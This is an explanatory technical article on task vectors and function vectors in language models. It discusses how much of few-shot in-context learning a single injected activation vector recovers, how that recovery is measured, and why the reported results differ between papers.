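# How much of few-shot prompting a single injected vector recovers

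## What does it mean to replace a few-shot prompt with one vector?

In-context learning is a language model's ability to infer a task from its prompt and perform it without any change to the model's weights. Given the prompt "France → Paris, Italy → Rome, Japan →", a capable model will continue with "Tokyo", although the word "capital" never appears. Each worked pair, such as "France → Paris", is a demonstration, and "Japan" is the query. A prompt with several demonstrations before the query is a few-shot prompt. "Japan →" alone is a zero-shot prompt, and it doesn't specify the task, since the arrow could also stand for a currency, a continent or a translation.

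*In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors* (Hendel, Geva and Globerson, 2023) and *Function Vectors in Large Language Models* (Todd, Li and colleagues, 2023) independently reported in October 2023 that a single vector can replace the demonstrations in a few-shot prompt, at least to some extent. Both groups computed a vector from the model's internal activity on few-shot prompts and inserted it while the model read a query without demonstrations. The model then tended to perform the task. The two kinds of vector differ in important ways, and understanding either requires a rough picture of how a language model works.

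### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words, pieces of words or symbols such as the arrow. An embedding layer turns each token into a vector, and further layers revise these vectors one after another. A token's hidden state at a given layer is its vector after that layer. LLaMA 7B, one of the models Hendel and colleagues used, has 32 layers, and each hidden state is a list of 4,096 numbers.

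The model predicts the next token from the final hidden state of the prompt's last token. It multiplies that state by a matrix with one row for each entry in its vocabulary, and the softmax function turns the resulting scores into probabilities (Kwon, Choi and Sohn, 2026, *Distributional Alignment as a Criterion for Designing Task Vectors in In-Context Learning*). In the capital-city prompt the last token is an arrow, so whatever the model computes about Japan has to reach the arrow's position before the top layer.

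Attention heads get it there. A head working at the final arrow can read from the hidden states at "Japan", "Paris" or any other earlier token, and it writes its result into the arrow's own hidden state. Each layer has several heads and also a multilayer perceptron, a small network that works on one position at a time. Li, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit In-context Learning*, liken the perceptron to an associative memory that retrieves information from the model's weights. Heads and perceptron alike add their output to the vector already in place. In the notation of Todd and colleagues, the last token's hidden state after layer ℓ is

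h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + m_ℓ + Σ_j a_ℓj

where m_ℓ is the perceptron's output and a_ℓj is the output of head j. All the terms are vectors of the same length. A researcher can therefore slip an extra term into the sum, and the later layers will process it like any other contribution.

Part of the appeal is that one vector takes far less storage. A model ordinarily keeps two vectors per layer for every demonstration token so that later tokens can read from them. Li and colleagues calculate that 100 tokens of demonstrations take about 26 million stored numbers in a model with LLaMA 7B's dimensions. One hidden state has 4,096. It would be surprising if a single vector could have the same effect as the demonstrations, and it would help explain what the demonstrations were doing.

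### The basic experiment

The procedure of Hendel and colleagues, applied to capital cities, goes like this:

1. Write a few-shot prompt that ends in a stand-in query, for example "France → Paris, Italy → Rome, Egypt →". Nobody wants the capital of Egypt; "Egypt" is a dummy query.
2. Run the model on this prompt and save the hidden state at the final arrow after some layer L. Call this vector θ, and throw everything else away.
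3. Start a fresh run on "Japan →", with no demonstrations.
4. When the fresh run reaches layer L, overwrite the arrow's hidden state with θ.
5. Let the remaining layers finish, and read off the most probable next token. The right answer is "Tokyo".

Step 4 erases all the information from "Japan" that had reached the arrow's position in the lower layers. (For the same reason, as Hendel and colleagues remark, the token in that position need not be an arrow.) But the hidden states of "Japan", one position to the left, remain intact, and attention heads above layer L can read from them. So if the model outputs "Tokyo", the upper layers have taken the country from "Japan" and, presumably, the rule from θ. The rule cannot have come from the demonstrations, because the fresh run contains none.

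The experiment would prove little without the dummy query. If the experimenter saved θ from a few-shot prompt that ended in "Japan →", the lower layers would process "Japan" along with the demonstrations, and by layer L they may already have retrieved "Tokyo". Copying θ would then copy the answer, and the experimenter would mistake it for a representation of the task. With "Egypt" in the extraction prompt, a copied answer would be "Cairo". The model can output "Tokyo" only if θ holds something that also works for a country it was not computed from, or if the model would have guessed "Tokyo" from the bare prompt anyway. To check for such guesses, researchers also run "Japan →" with no intervention.

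There are other ways to keep the query out of the vector. Hendel and colleagues tried blocking the arrow's attention to the query but abandoned this because it worked badly. *Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) defines the extraction prompt as input-output pairs only, so the vector contains no explicit information about the test input. A common variant, described in *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025), averages the arrow's hidden state over many few-shot prompts for the same task, which should remove most of the information specific to any one query.

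The experimenter chooses the layer L. Hendel and colleagues try different layers on a development set, a batch of examples held back for this purpose, and keep the layer that gives the best accuracy. Re-running the method, Kwon and colleagues choose L separately for each task with 32 labelled examples. The vector thus benefits from some labelled data beyond its own demonstrations, which an ordinary few-shot prompt does not need.

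### Three kinds of injected vector

An injected vector is any vector that a researcher inserts into the hidden states during a run. The literature has three main kinds, and their names are easy to confuse.

The θ of the basic experiment is a *task vector*. Researchers read it at the last token of a few-shot prompt, at one layer, and use it to overwrite the hidden state in the same position of a zero-shot run. Work on model editing had already used the term for the difference between the weights of a fine-tuned model and those of the original, and Hendel and colleagues acknowledge that they overload it. Later papers use it more loosely still. Ding, Shi and Zhang (2026), in *Two Vectors Replace In-Context Demos*, describe the task vector as added at an intermediate layer, and *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (2025) also treats it as an addition. The difference matters because overwriting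 erases whatever the zero-shot prompt had put at that position, while adding keeps it, so the upper layers process a mixture of the two.

The *function vector* of Todd and colleagues is an addition from the start, and they build it from selected parts of the hidden state. They look only at attention heads, on the grounds that heads are what moves information between tokens, and ask which heads carry the task. To find out, they spoil the demonstrations by shuffling the labels: "France → Rome, Italy → Lima, Peru → Paris, Japan →". The model can no longer infer the rule reliably, so the probability of "Tokyo" tends to fall. They then repeat the run with one change. At the last token they replace the output of a single head with that head's average output on intact prompts for the same task, and they record how far the probability of the right answer rises:

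effect of head (ℓ, j) = P(right answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(right answer, on the shuffled prompt as it stands)

A head that restores much of the lost probability was presumably carrying information about the task. Todd and colleagues average the effect over 25 shuffled prompts per task and over all the tasks in the selection set (18 of them for GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters), rank the heads, and keep the top few. For GPT-J they keep 10 heads out of 448. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 they keep 100 out of 5,120. With H for the chosen set, the function vector for task t is

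v_t = Σ ā_ℓj(t), summed over the heads (ℓ, j) in H

where ā_ℓj(t) is the mean output of head j in layer ℓ at the last token, taken over 100 intact prompts of ten demonstrations each. The queries differ from prompt to prompt, so the averaging does roughly the job of the dummy query. The set H is the same for every task. Whatever distinguishes the function vector for capitals from the one for antonyms therefore lies in the averages, since the choice of heads is common to both.

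Todd and colleagues add the vector to the last token's hidden state at one layer, h′_ℓ = h_ℓ + v_t, usually about a third of the way up the model (layer 9 of 28 in GPT-J). This is an approximation, because the chosen heads sit in different layers and their outputs would normally arrive at different stages. Todd and colleagues justify pooling the outputs on the grounds that all heads write into the same space and that earlier work found neighbouring layers to be nearly interchangeable.

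The *in-context vector*, which Sheng Liu and colleagues introduced in 2023, is computed differently. According to Yang and colleagues, the inputs and outputs of the demonstrations go into the model separately. If the demonstrations pair rude sentences with polite rewrites, for instance, the model reads the rude sentence in one run and the polite one in another. For each pair, the researcher subtracts the hidden states of the input from those of the output, then extracts the principal direction of the differences, the direction along which they vary most. The computation covers all layers at once. To apply the vector, the researcher multiplies it by a strength factor and adds it to the hidden states at every layer, and continues to do so as the model generates its answer.

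The in-context vector fits awkwardly in this family for two reasons. First, by Li and colleagues' count, the method stores one vector per layer, which in a model with LLaMA 7B's dimensions means 32 times as many numbers as a task vector. Second, if the model processes inputs and outputs separately, the extraction never involves a few-shot prompt. The vector may still change the model's behavior very effectively, but it doesn't record what the model computes while it learns from a prompt.

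| Injected vector | Where researchers read it | Where they insert it | Overwrites or adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector | Hidden state at the last token of a few-shot prompt, one layer | Same position and layer in a zero-shot run | Overwrites |
| Function vector | Mean outputs of a few selected attention heads at the last token, summed | Last token's hidden state, one layer | Adds |
| In-context vector | Differences between the hidden states of demonstration outputs and inputs, all layers | Hidden states at every layer, throughout generation | Adds |

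### The hypothesis behind the experiment

Hendel and colleagues wanted the experiment to test an idea about learning. In ordinary machine learning a training procedure turns a set of examples into parameters, and afterwards nobody needs the examples. A linear classifier, for one, boils its training set down to a list of coefficients θ and judges every new input x by the product θ · x. Hendel and colleagues propose that in-context learning has the same shape. Let T be the model, S the demonstrations and x the query. Their hypothesis is

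T([S, x]) = f(x; A(S))

The left side is the model's output on the whole few-shot prompt. The right side splits the computation into two stages. The learning algorithm A turns the demonstrations S into a vector θ = A(S) without using the query, and f then applies the rule in θ to the query without using the demonstrations again. In the paper's concrete version, the first L layers at the arrow token compute A, and the layers above compute f.

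The transformer architecture these models use doesn't require this split. Attention gives every layer access to both the demonstrations and the query, so the model could instead do something like a nearest-neighbor search, comparing the query with each demonstration, finding the closest, and copying or adapting its label. To do this, the model needs access to the individual examples while processing the query.

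Kwon and colleagues derive a similar split from probability theory. They adopt a Bayesian account in which the demonstrations S affect the answer y only through a latent task concept v, so P(y | x, S) is the integral of P(y | x, v) P(v | S) over all possible v. The integral accounts for uncertainty about which task the demonstrations show. A single injected vector must represent one task or a blend of several, and a blend of two candidate tasks may not behave like uncertainty between them.

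The recovered fraction is roughly the share of few-shot performance that the vector restores. It is evidence about the hypothesis because the injection run is an attempt to compute the right-hand side of the equation directly. If the equation held exactly and θ captured all of A(S), the bare query with θ would always get the same answer as the full few-shot prompt, and the fraction would be 1. A lower fraction is harder to interpret. The effect of the demonstrations on that task may not fit into one vector, or it may fit but the extraction missed some of it, because L was the wrong layer, the dummy query left a residue, or the model held part of the task information at other tokens. Researchers can begin to separate these explanations by finding a vector through optimization instead of reading it off the activations.

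A high recovered fraction shows that one vector is enough to drive the upper layers when the demonstrations are absent. In a normal few-shot run the demonstrations are present, and the heads above layer L can still attend to them even if there is already a good summary at the arrow, so a high fraction doesn't show that the model relies on that summary alone. Hendel and colleagues nonetheless conclude that in-context learning works "by compressing a given training set into a single task vector". This is the stronger claim of a one-vector bottleneck, in which the model compresses all the demonstrations into one vector and then uses nothing else. Todd and colleagues are more guarded, and describe function vectors as triggers for procedures that the model can already carry out and as an incomplete account of in-context learning. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) proposes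 instead that the injected vector acts like a single representative demonstration. That interpretation and the bottleneck would both predict a high recovered fraction on a task where one good demonstration is nearly as useful as ten. They should make different predictions on tasks where no single demonstration could convey the rule.

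## How is recovery measured?

A recovered fraction rests on three accuracies for the same set of queries. Z is the model's zero-shot accuracy, F its few-shot accuracy, and V its accuracy on the bare query with the vector injected. There are two common ways to combine them:

recovery ratio = V / F

gap closed = (V − Z) / (F − Z)

The ratio credits the vector with every right answer in the injected run, including answers the model would have given anyway. The gap closed subtracts those first. A vector that does nothing at all has a gap closed of 0, but its recovery ratio is Z/F, which can be quite high. In general, writing r₀ for Z/F,

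gap closed = (recovery ratio − r₀) / (1 − r₀)

so the two nearly agree when the model is helpless without demonstrations, and they drift apart as the bare prompt gives away more of the task. Suppose Z is 60%, V is 62% and F is 64%. The recovery ratio is 0.97 and the gap closed is 0.50, and neither number is much use. The ratio mostly reflects Z. The gap closed rests on so small a difference that, in a test of 50 queries, one more right answer would lift it from 0.50 to 1. Where demonstrations barely help, there is little to recover and no good way to measure it.

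### A worked example

*Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* provides numbers for a more typical case. Averaged over all its tasks, Llama-13B scored 10.28% zero-shot, 72.26% with a task vector and 81.52% with four demonstrations in the prompt. Therefore

recovery ratio = 72.26 / 81.52 ≈ 0.89

gap closed = (72.26 − 10.28) / (81.52 − 10.28) = 61.98 / 71.24 ≈ 0.87

The choice of formula hardly matters here because Z is low. The two formulas give results that differ by about 0.02, and the variation across the paper's five repeated trials changes the gap closed by the same amount.

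Z is low partly because the bare prompt is just a word and an arrow. Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, used prompts that name the task, such as "What is the antonym of {X}?", which a model can often answer correctly with no help. Across 12 tasks, accuracy with the vector correlated with zero-shot accuracy (0.72 to 0.87, depending on the model). Nadaf concludes that the vectors redirect abilities the model already has. That may well be right, but some of the correlation probably arises because V includes the queries that the model could answer without the vector.

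### Which few-shot prompt is the reference?

The vectors in the worked example came from prompts with ten demonstrations, while F came from prompts with four. This mismatch makes recovery look higher, because few-shot accuracy was still rising with the number of demonstrations. It averaged 72.92% with two and 81.52% with four. With the two-shot score as F, the same vectors would have a recovery ratio of 0.99. With the one-shot score as F, they would score higher than the prompt in four of the paper's five task categories. The fair reference is the ten-shot score, which is missing from the comparison on Llama-13B. If that score were 85%, for example, the recovery ratio would be 0.85 and the gap closed would be 0.83.

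The mismatch is smaller in *Steering off Course*, where Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues (2025) tested function vectors and task vectors on up to 36 models and divided every score by five-shot accuracy. Their function vectors came from ten-shot prompts. They acknowledge that this slightly overstates recovery, but ten demonstrations were only marginally better than five on their tasks. Their task vectors came from five-shot prompts, the same number of demonstrations as the baseline.

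Function vectors have another advantage that the usual comparison does not correct for. Todd and colleagues average over 100 prompts, so up to 1,000 demonstrations contribute to a vector that is then compared with a single ten-shot prompt. This is a problem for the claim that the vector holds what the model learned from one particular prompt, but not for testing whether any single vector can make the model perform the task.

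Some papers also report a "recovery" with a different denominator. In *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) rebuild a function vector as a weighted sum of the contributions of individual demonstrations, then divide the rebuilt vector's accuracy by the original vector's. A value near 1 means the rebuilt vector is about as accurate as the original, but the ratio doesn't measure how much of few-shot accuracy the original recovered.

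### Which queries count?

Todd and colleagues score the vector only on queries that the model answers correctly with ten demonstrations. F is therefore 100% on that subset, so the vector's accuracy equals its recovery ratio.

The filter can raise the vector's accuracy while lowering the recovery ratio. Suppose the model answers 80 of 100 queries correctly few-shot and 60 with the vector, and 56 of those 60 are among the 80. Over all queries, V is 60% and the recovery ratio is 60/80 = 0.75. After filtering, V is 56/80 = 70%, and so is the ratio. The ratio falls because the filter discards the four queries that the model answered correctly with the vector but not with the demonstrations. Filtered and unfiltered accuracies are therefore not directly comparable. In practice the distortion may be small. When Todd and colleagues dropped the filter for GPT-J, accuracy fell only slightly, and only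 on a few tasks.

They also leave out whole tasks on which the model, given ten demonstrations, does no better than always giving the most common answer. This seems reasonable, since F − Z is likely to be tiny or meaningless there, but it means that their averages describe only tasks the model can learn from a prompt.

### Who picks the layer and the strength?

Adding a vector requires choosing at least a layer and a strength, the factor that multiplies the vector. A function vector also requires choosing the number of attention heads. Da Silva and colleagues tried eight head counts and eight strengths at every layer, or 2,048 combinations in a 32-layer model. When they used the best layer but kept the default strength and head counts, function vectors reached 90% of five-shot accuracy in 20% of model-task pairs. The full search raised that share to 52%.

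Much of that improvement is presumably real. A sum of a few heads' outputs can be too small to affect the hidden state, and in one 7-billion-parameter Mistral model the country-capital vector did nothing useful until it included 128 heads. But the test set for each task had only 50 word pairs, and the reported score is the maximum over all the settings, some of which will do well by luck. If 32 layers each had a true accuracy of 70% and their errors on 50 queries were independent, the best layer would score about 83% on average. Errors at neighboring layers are not independent, so the real inflation is smaller, but it still favors the vector.

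Papers commonly report the score from the best setting. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* gives the score of the single best layer, and Wang and colleagues and Nadaf take the maximum over layers and strengths. Hendel and colleagues avoid this by choosing the setting on a development set. Todd and colleagues mostly use one layer per model, which can understate recovery if a task's best layer is elsewhere. Da Silva and colleagues also report the average over layers. For task vectors, this average is often low even where the peak is high, so someone who had to guess the layer would recover much less than the peak score.

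### What counts as a right answer?

Papers score even one-word answers differently. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* checks the next word. Todd and colleagues check only the first token of the answer, so "New" could count as "New Delhi". For most tasks, Nadaf lets the model write up to five tokens and looks for the answer anywhere in them. Applying the same rule to Z, V and F removes some of the effect of these differences, but scores from different papers are still not quite comparable. Longer answers need another kind of score, often from a second language model acting as judge, whose errors then affect all three accuracies.

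Accuracy also ignores everything below the top answer. Kwon and colleagues propose comparing whole distributions instead. Write P_few for the next-token probabilities after the few-shot prompt and P_vec for those with the vector. Their measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two, averaged over queries:

d = average over queries of Σ_c P_few(c) · log( P_few(c) / P_vec(c) )

where c runs over the permitted answers. Suppose the few-shot prompt gives "positive" a probability of 0.9 and the vector gives it 0.55. Both runs answer "positive", so accuracy can't tell them apart, but the divergence is about 0.29, where identical distributions would give 0. Kwon and colleagues tested four extraction methods on four classification datasets and two models, with 20 random draws of 30 demonstrations. Lower divergence went with higher accuracy, and most of the correlations were stronger than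 0.6.

The divergence measures how closely the run with the injected vector matches the few-shot run, not whether its answers are correct, so it needs no labelled test answers. A vector that corrects a few-shot mistake therefore scores worse. This suits a test of the two-stage hypothesis of Hendel and colleagues, which implies that the vector should reproduce the few-shot run's mistakes too, though it seems the wrong measure for someone who just wants to replace a long prompt to save compute. A recovery ratio of 1 doesn't show that the mistakes match, because the two runs could still fail on entirely different queries.

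### Chance and averages

On a sentiment task with equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, a model without demonstrations may not answer with either label, so Z can be close to 0. Injecting a vector that makes the model output "positive" every time gives a V of 50%. If F is 95%, the recovery ratio and the gap closed are both about 0.53, even though the vector has supplied only the form of the answer. Subtracting the chance level c instead of Z, as in (V − c)/(F − c), gives 0.

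Correcting for chance can greatly reduce the measured recovery. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* uses a task that swaps upper and lower case as a two-way test, on which Llama-7B scored 100% few-shot and 55% with the vector. The recovery ratio is 0.55, but it falls to 0.10 after correcting for chance accuracy of 50%. Kwon and colleagues' set-up largely avoids this problem because it compares only the probabilities of the permitted labels. Zero-shot accuracy then starts near chance, so the gap closed, which subtracts zero-shot accuracy, roughly corrects for chance.

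Averaging over tasks hides such failures. The table below repeats the Llama-13B results from the worked example, by category, with four-shot accuracy as the reference. The last two columns are calculated from the first three.

| Category | Zero-shot (%) | With vector (%) | Four-shot (%) | Recovery ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | 6.90 | 68.80 | 84.80 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Algorithmic | 15.60 | 86.20 | 88.07 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
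| Translation | 7.00 | 73.53 | 83.27 | 0.88 | 0.87 |
| Linguistic | 12.44 | 85.24 | 88.89 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| Two-way mappings | 8.27 | 50.67 | 67.16 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| All tasks | 10.28 | 72.26 | 81.52 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Translation is the only category with a recovery close to the overall 0.87. The overall figure also depends on the mix of tasks, because the averages appear to weight every task equally. The nine linguistic tasks therefore count for more than twice as much as the four knowledge tasks.

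Averages can also hide failures within a task. Nadaf found that average accuracy with the vector almost never fell below zero-shot accuracy, but points out that the vector could still have harmed individual queries. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) describes earlier experiments in which injected vectors helped on average but had no effect, or a harmful one, on some samples. A rise from 10% to 72%, for example, could mean that 62 queries in 100 went from wrong to right, or that 70 did and 8 went from right to wrong.

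### When the score rises for the wrong reason

The simplest control is a random vector of the same length as the real one. In *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026), a function vector for the pattern ABA, in which the third item repeats the first, raised Gemma 2 2B's zero-shot accuracy from 1% to 86%. With random vectors of the same length, accuracy was 0.5%, so merely disturbing the hidden state does not explain the improvement. This control is weak because it cannot rule out that the vector encodes a different task whose answers sometimes match the correct ones.

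A 2026 experiment with Llama-3.2-3B used twelve tasks, each shifting a month forward by a fixed k from 0 to 11. With k = 3, for example, March becomes June. The experimenters made function vectors by the method of Todd and colleagues, but drew the demonstrations from six different pools of months: one with all twelve months, one with nine, two half-years, and two with four months each. The number of demonstrations per prompt stayed the same, so smaller pools meant more repetition. Prompts from the full pool had 8.6 distinct months on average, and those from a four-month pool had 3.0.

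The vectors passed the usual checks. The model could do the task from the few-shot prompts, and on its weakest shift it did better with the half-year pools (above 0.8) than with the full pool (0.38). Vectors from separate halves of the prompts pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.98, where 1 means identical. Injecting even the worst pool's vectors raised zero-shot accuracy from 0.08 to 0.26 and made the right answer 3.3 times as likely.

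But the vectors from the four smaller pools largely ignored k. Whatever the shift, the model tended to answer with a month next to the one in the query, so that "October" led to "September" or "November". The average concealed this because an adjacent month is the right answer for k = 1 or k = 11, and only one month off for k = 0. If the vectors had succeeded completely on those three shifts and failed on the other nine, average accuracy would have been 3/12 = 0.25, very close to the 0.26 observed. (The baseline has a similar explanation: without a vector the model repeats the query month, which is right for one shift in twelve.)

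The experimenters found the problem by reading the injected outputs and counting how far each one was from the correct month. They then turned the comparison into a score:

margin = share of outputs that are correct − share that are adjacent to the query month

The experimenters averaged the margin over the nine shifts from 2 to 10, where the intended task and its rival give different answers. A margin of +1 means the model always performs the intended shift, and −1 means it always gives a neighbor. The twelve-month pool scored +0.35 and the nine-month pool +0.34. The half-year pools scored −0.31 and −0.46, and the four-month pools −0.70 and −0.94. The September–December pool scored exactly −1 on queries from those same four months, so unfamiliar queries can't explain the failure. None of the 672 combinations of layer and strength they tried fixed the faulty vectors.

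The experimenters attribute the failures to the small number of distinct inputs in the faulty pools, but those pools were also all unbroken runs of months, so the experiment doesn't fully separate the two explanations. It also covers only one model and one family of tasks. When the experimenters tried the hidden-state method of Hendel and colleagues, the margin was negative for every pool, including the full one. Still, the few-shot runs got the shift right even for months absent from the demonstrations. The model had worked out k from the prompt, but the vector taken from the same kind of prompt did not preserve it. Measuring only average accuracy would not have revealed this loss.

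Months are an unusually tidy case, but other tasks can be ambiguous too. Wang and colleagues build prompts in which two thirds of the demonstrations fit more than one task, much as "NATO → NATO" fits both copying a word and putting it in capitals. Test queries can also be ambiguous. If two candidate tasks give the same answer to a query, that query can't distinguish between them.

### What to report

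Experimenters should report Z, V and F for each task, measured on the same unfiltered queries, so that readers can calculate whichever fraction they prefer. The report should also include the number of queries, the spread over repeated runs, the scoring rule and the chance level. F should come from the same number of demonstrations as the vector, and ideally the same demonstrations. Experimenters should choose the layer, strength and head count on one set of queries and report the score on another.

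A report of recovery should also include how many queries went from wrong to right and from right to wrong, and how often the injected run gives the same answer as the few-shot run. To identify the task, the experimenter needs the number of distinct inputs in the extraction prompts, a control vector from a related task, and a count of the wrong answers that match the most plausible rival task. That count requires no further model runs, since the outputs already exist.

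## How much is recovered on tasks with one-word answers?

When the answer is a single word, one injected vector usually recovers more than half of few-shot accuracy and sometimes all of it. In the first two papers to measure this, Hendel and colleagues recovered 80–90% by overwriting a hidden state in models with 2.8 to 30 billion parameters, while Todd and colleagues recovered 57.5% on GPT-J and 83.8% on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 by adding a function vector. Recovery varies even more between tasks. On GPT-J, the function vector recovers 83% of few-shot accuracy for capital cities and 20% for past tenses.

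### Overwriting a hidden state

Hendel and colleagues tested seven models on 18 tasks of four kinds: simple operations on letters and lists, translation of single words, grammar, and factual knowledge. Every answer is one token long, so the vector has to change only one prediction. The models averaged 10–20% accuracy without demonstrations, which leaves a lot for the vector to recover.

Across the 18 tasks, LLaMA 13B averaged 14.9% zero-shot, 79.3% with the vector and 86.8% few-shot. That gives a recovery ratio of 0.91 and a gap closed of 0.90, close to the 0.89 and 0.87 that *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* later found with a different mix of tasks. Model size seems to matter little, since the recovery ratio for the smallest model, Pythia 2.8B, is 0.87. The table shows eight of the tasks for LLaMA 13B, with the last two columns calculated from the others.

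| Task | Zero-shot | With vector | Few-shot | Recovery ratio | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Present to past tense | 0.01 | 1.00 | 0.98 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
| First item of a list | 0.77 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Country to capital | 0.17 | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Antonyms | 0.19 | 0.74 | 0.80 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| English to French | 0.15 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.80 |
| Last item of a list | 0.07 | 0.70 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.74 |
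| French to English | 0.25 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| Previous letter | 0.05 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.64 |

Nearly all the scores with the vector and with demonstrations are multiples of 0.02, which suggests that each task had 50 test queries. If so, the two scores differ by one query on the past-tense task and one on the capitals task, which is too small to be meaningful. They differ by eleven queries on the task of giving the last item of a list.

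The vector often beats the prompt when the task is to give the next letter of the alphabet. GPT-J scored 1.00 with the vector and 0.86 with demonstrations, and Pythia 12B scored 0.96 and 0.76. All three LLaMA models also scored higher with the vector, by smaller margins. Perhaps the demonstrations interfere with a sequence the model has already learned, though Hendel and colleagues do not test this. Every model does much worse at giving the previous letter, with or without the vector.

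A task that transfers badly in one model can transfer well in another. For English to Spanish, Pythia 2.8B scored 0.26 with the vector and 0.76 few-shot, while LLaMA 13B scored 0.78 and 0.82. For converting a capital letter to lowercase, GPT-J scored only 0.46 with the vector and 1.00 few-shot, while all three Pythia models scored 1.00 with the vector. The table is therefore not a reliable ranking of how well each task fits into one vector. Some of the low scores probably come from the layer, the prompt that supplied the vector, or a quirk of the model.

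### Adding a function vector

Todd and colleagues present their main results on six tasks: antonyms, capitalization, capitals, English to French, past tenses and plurals. They keep only the queries that the model answers correctly with a few-shot prompt, so accuracy with the vector is also the recovery ratio.

| Model | Zero-shot (%) | With function vector (%) | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J (6B) | 5.5 | 57.5 | 0.55 |
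| GPT-NeoX (20B) | 6.7 | 57.1 | 0.54 |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 8.2 | 83.8 | 0.82 |

On 34 further tasks, the vector reached 46.1% in GPT-J and 74.2% in Llama 2. Some of these tasks have longer inputs, such as sentences in which the model has to find a person's name. In GPT-J, the vector had little effect on four tasks: putting a word's first letter in lower case, matching athletes to sports, giving synonyms, and classifying the sentiment of film reviews.

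For the six main tasks, Todd and colleagues also give separate scores on GPT-J: 83.2% for capitals, 70.5% for capitalization, 48.2% for antonyms, 47.0% for plurals, 44.7% for English to French and 19.7% for past tenses. (Their mean is 52.2%, a little below the 57.5% in the table, so they presumably come from a different run.)

The past-tense vector that scored 19.7% does much better in ordinary sentences. Todd and colleagues placed the verb in five sentence openings, such as "The word 'x', means", and let GPT-J continue. The right past tense appeared within five tokens 49–67% of the time for four of the openings and 16% for the fifth, compared with less than 1% without the vector. This test is more generous, because the model has five tokens in which to produce the answer and receives the vector at every step, but English to French had the same advantages and did not improve in the same way.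 Past-tense accuracy also improves on the original bare prompt if each attention head's output is added at its own layer instead of with the others at layer 9. So the heads' outputs already contained the information, and at least part of the loss came from how they were injected.

A vector could also score well simply by making city names more probable, with the model picking the right city from its knowledge of the country. Multiplying the capitals vector by the model's output matrix, which turns a hidden state into word scores, does put Moscow, Bangkok and Paris at the top. To test whether this is enough, Todd and colleagues used optimization to construct a second vector that gives almost exactly the same probabilities over all 50,000 tokens. It scored 29.0% on capitals, against 83.2% for the original, but came closer on antonyms (39.6% against 48.2%) and English to French (42.0% against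 44.7%). When the second vector matched only the 100 most probable words, it scored just 4.8% on both antonyms and French. The function vector therefore carries more than a list of likely outputs, although on some tasks a vector that closely matches its whole output distribution does nearly as well.

### Why do the two results differ?

GPT-J is the only model in both papers, and three of the tasks are nearly identical. The table's ratio for adding a vector is the filtered accuracy from Todd and colleagues.

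| Task on GPT-J | Overwriting: vector / few-shot | Ratio, overwriting | Ratio, adding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country to capital | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Antonyms | 0.68 / 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Present to past tense | 0.76 / 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.20 |

The choice of model and tasks cannot explain these differences, though it may explain part of the difference between the overall averages. The antonym figures make overwriting look somewhat better than it is. GPT-J already gets 43% of antonyms right zero-shot in Hendel and colleagues' set-up, so overwriting closes only 0.71 of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy.

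The two methods differ in both what they insert and how they insert it, but one experiment by Todd and colleagues comes closer to a direct comparison of adding and overwriting. They averaged the whole hidden state at the last token over many few-shot prompts, which is nearly what Hendel and colleagues use, and added it to the bare prompt's hidden state. Accuracy on the six tasks rose from 5.5% to 9.5%, a gap closed of 0.04. Since overwriting with a very similar vector keeps most of few-shot accuracy, adding seems to be the reason for the small gain, though the experiments also differ in other ways.

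Averaging seems unlikely to blur something that a single prompt preserves. In *In-Context Learning State Vector with Inner and Momentum Optimization*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) replace the attention outputs at the last token in the lower layers, an intervention much like overwriting the hidden state. When they averaged the replacement over several positions in the prompt, zero-shot accuracy on GPT-J improved by 5.9%. *Label Words as Local Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2024) also overwrites with an average, but over many prompts. On a knowledge task, the result matched few-shot accuracy once the prompts had three or more demonstrations. However, the receiving prompt contained dummy demonstrations, not just the query.

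The layer matters more. Todd and colleagues chose layer 9 of GPT-J because it suits function vectors, and they seem to have used it for the averaged state too. When they added the averaged antonym state at layer 12, accuracy reached 24.3%, which is far better than 9.5% but still far below what overwriting achieves.

The two papers also word their prompts differently. Hendel and colleagues put an arrow after the query, whereas Todd and colleagues write "Q:" before it and "A:" after it. With 20 other templates, the function vector averaged 40.0% on GPT-J, with a standard deviation of 16.7 points. A difference of that size could account for a good part of the gap on a single task, but the two papers don't show how much.

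The averaged state does contain the task. Todd and colleagues also added it to prompts with ten demonstrations whose labels they had shuffled, and accuracy rose from 39.1% to 79.5%, compared with 90.8% for the function vector. So adding the averaged state works quite well when the prompt has the right form but fails when the prompt is bare. This may be because adding keeps the prompt's own hidden state, which overwriting erases. In a bare prompt, that state reflects what the model would do without demonstrations. GPT-J often repeats the query, answering "December" with "December", and this tendency competes with the added task. In a shuffled prompt, the hidden state already favors a word of roughly the right kind, so it interferes less. This explanation fits the numbers, but it is a conjecture.

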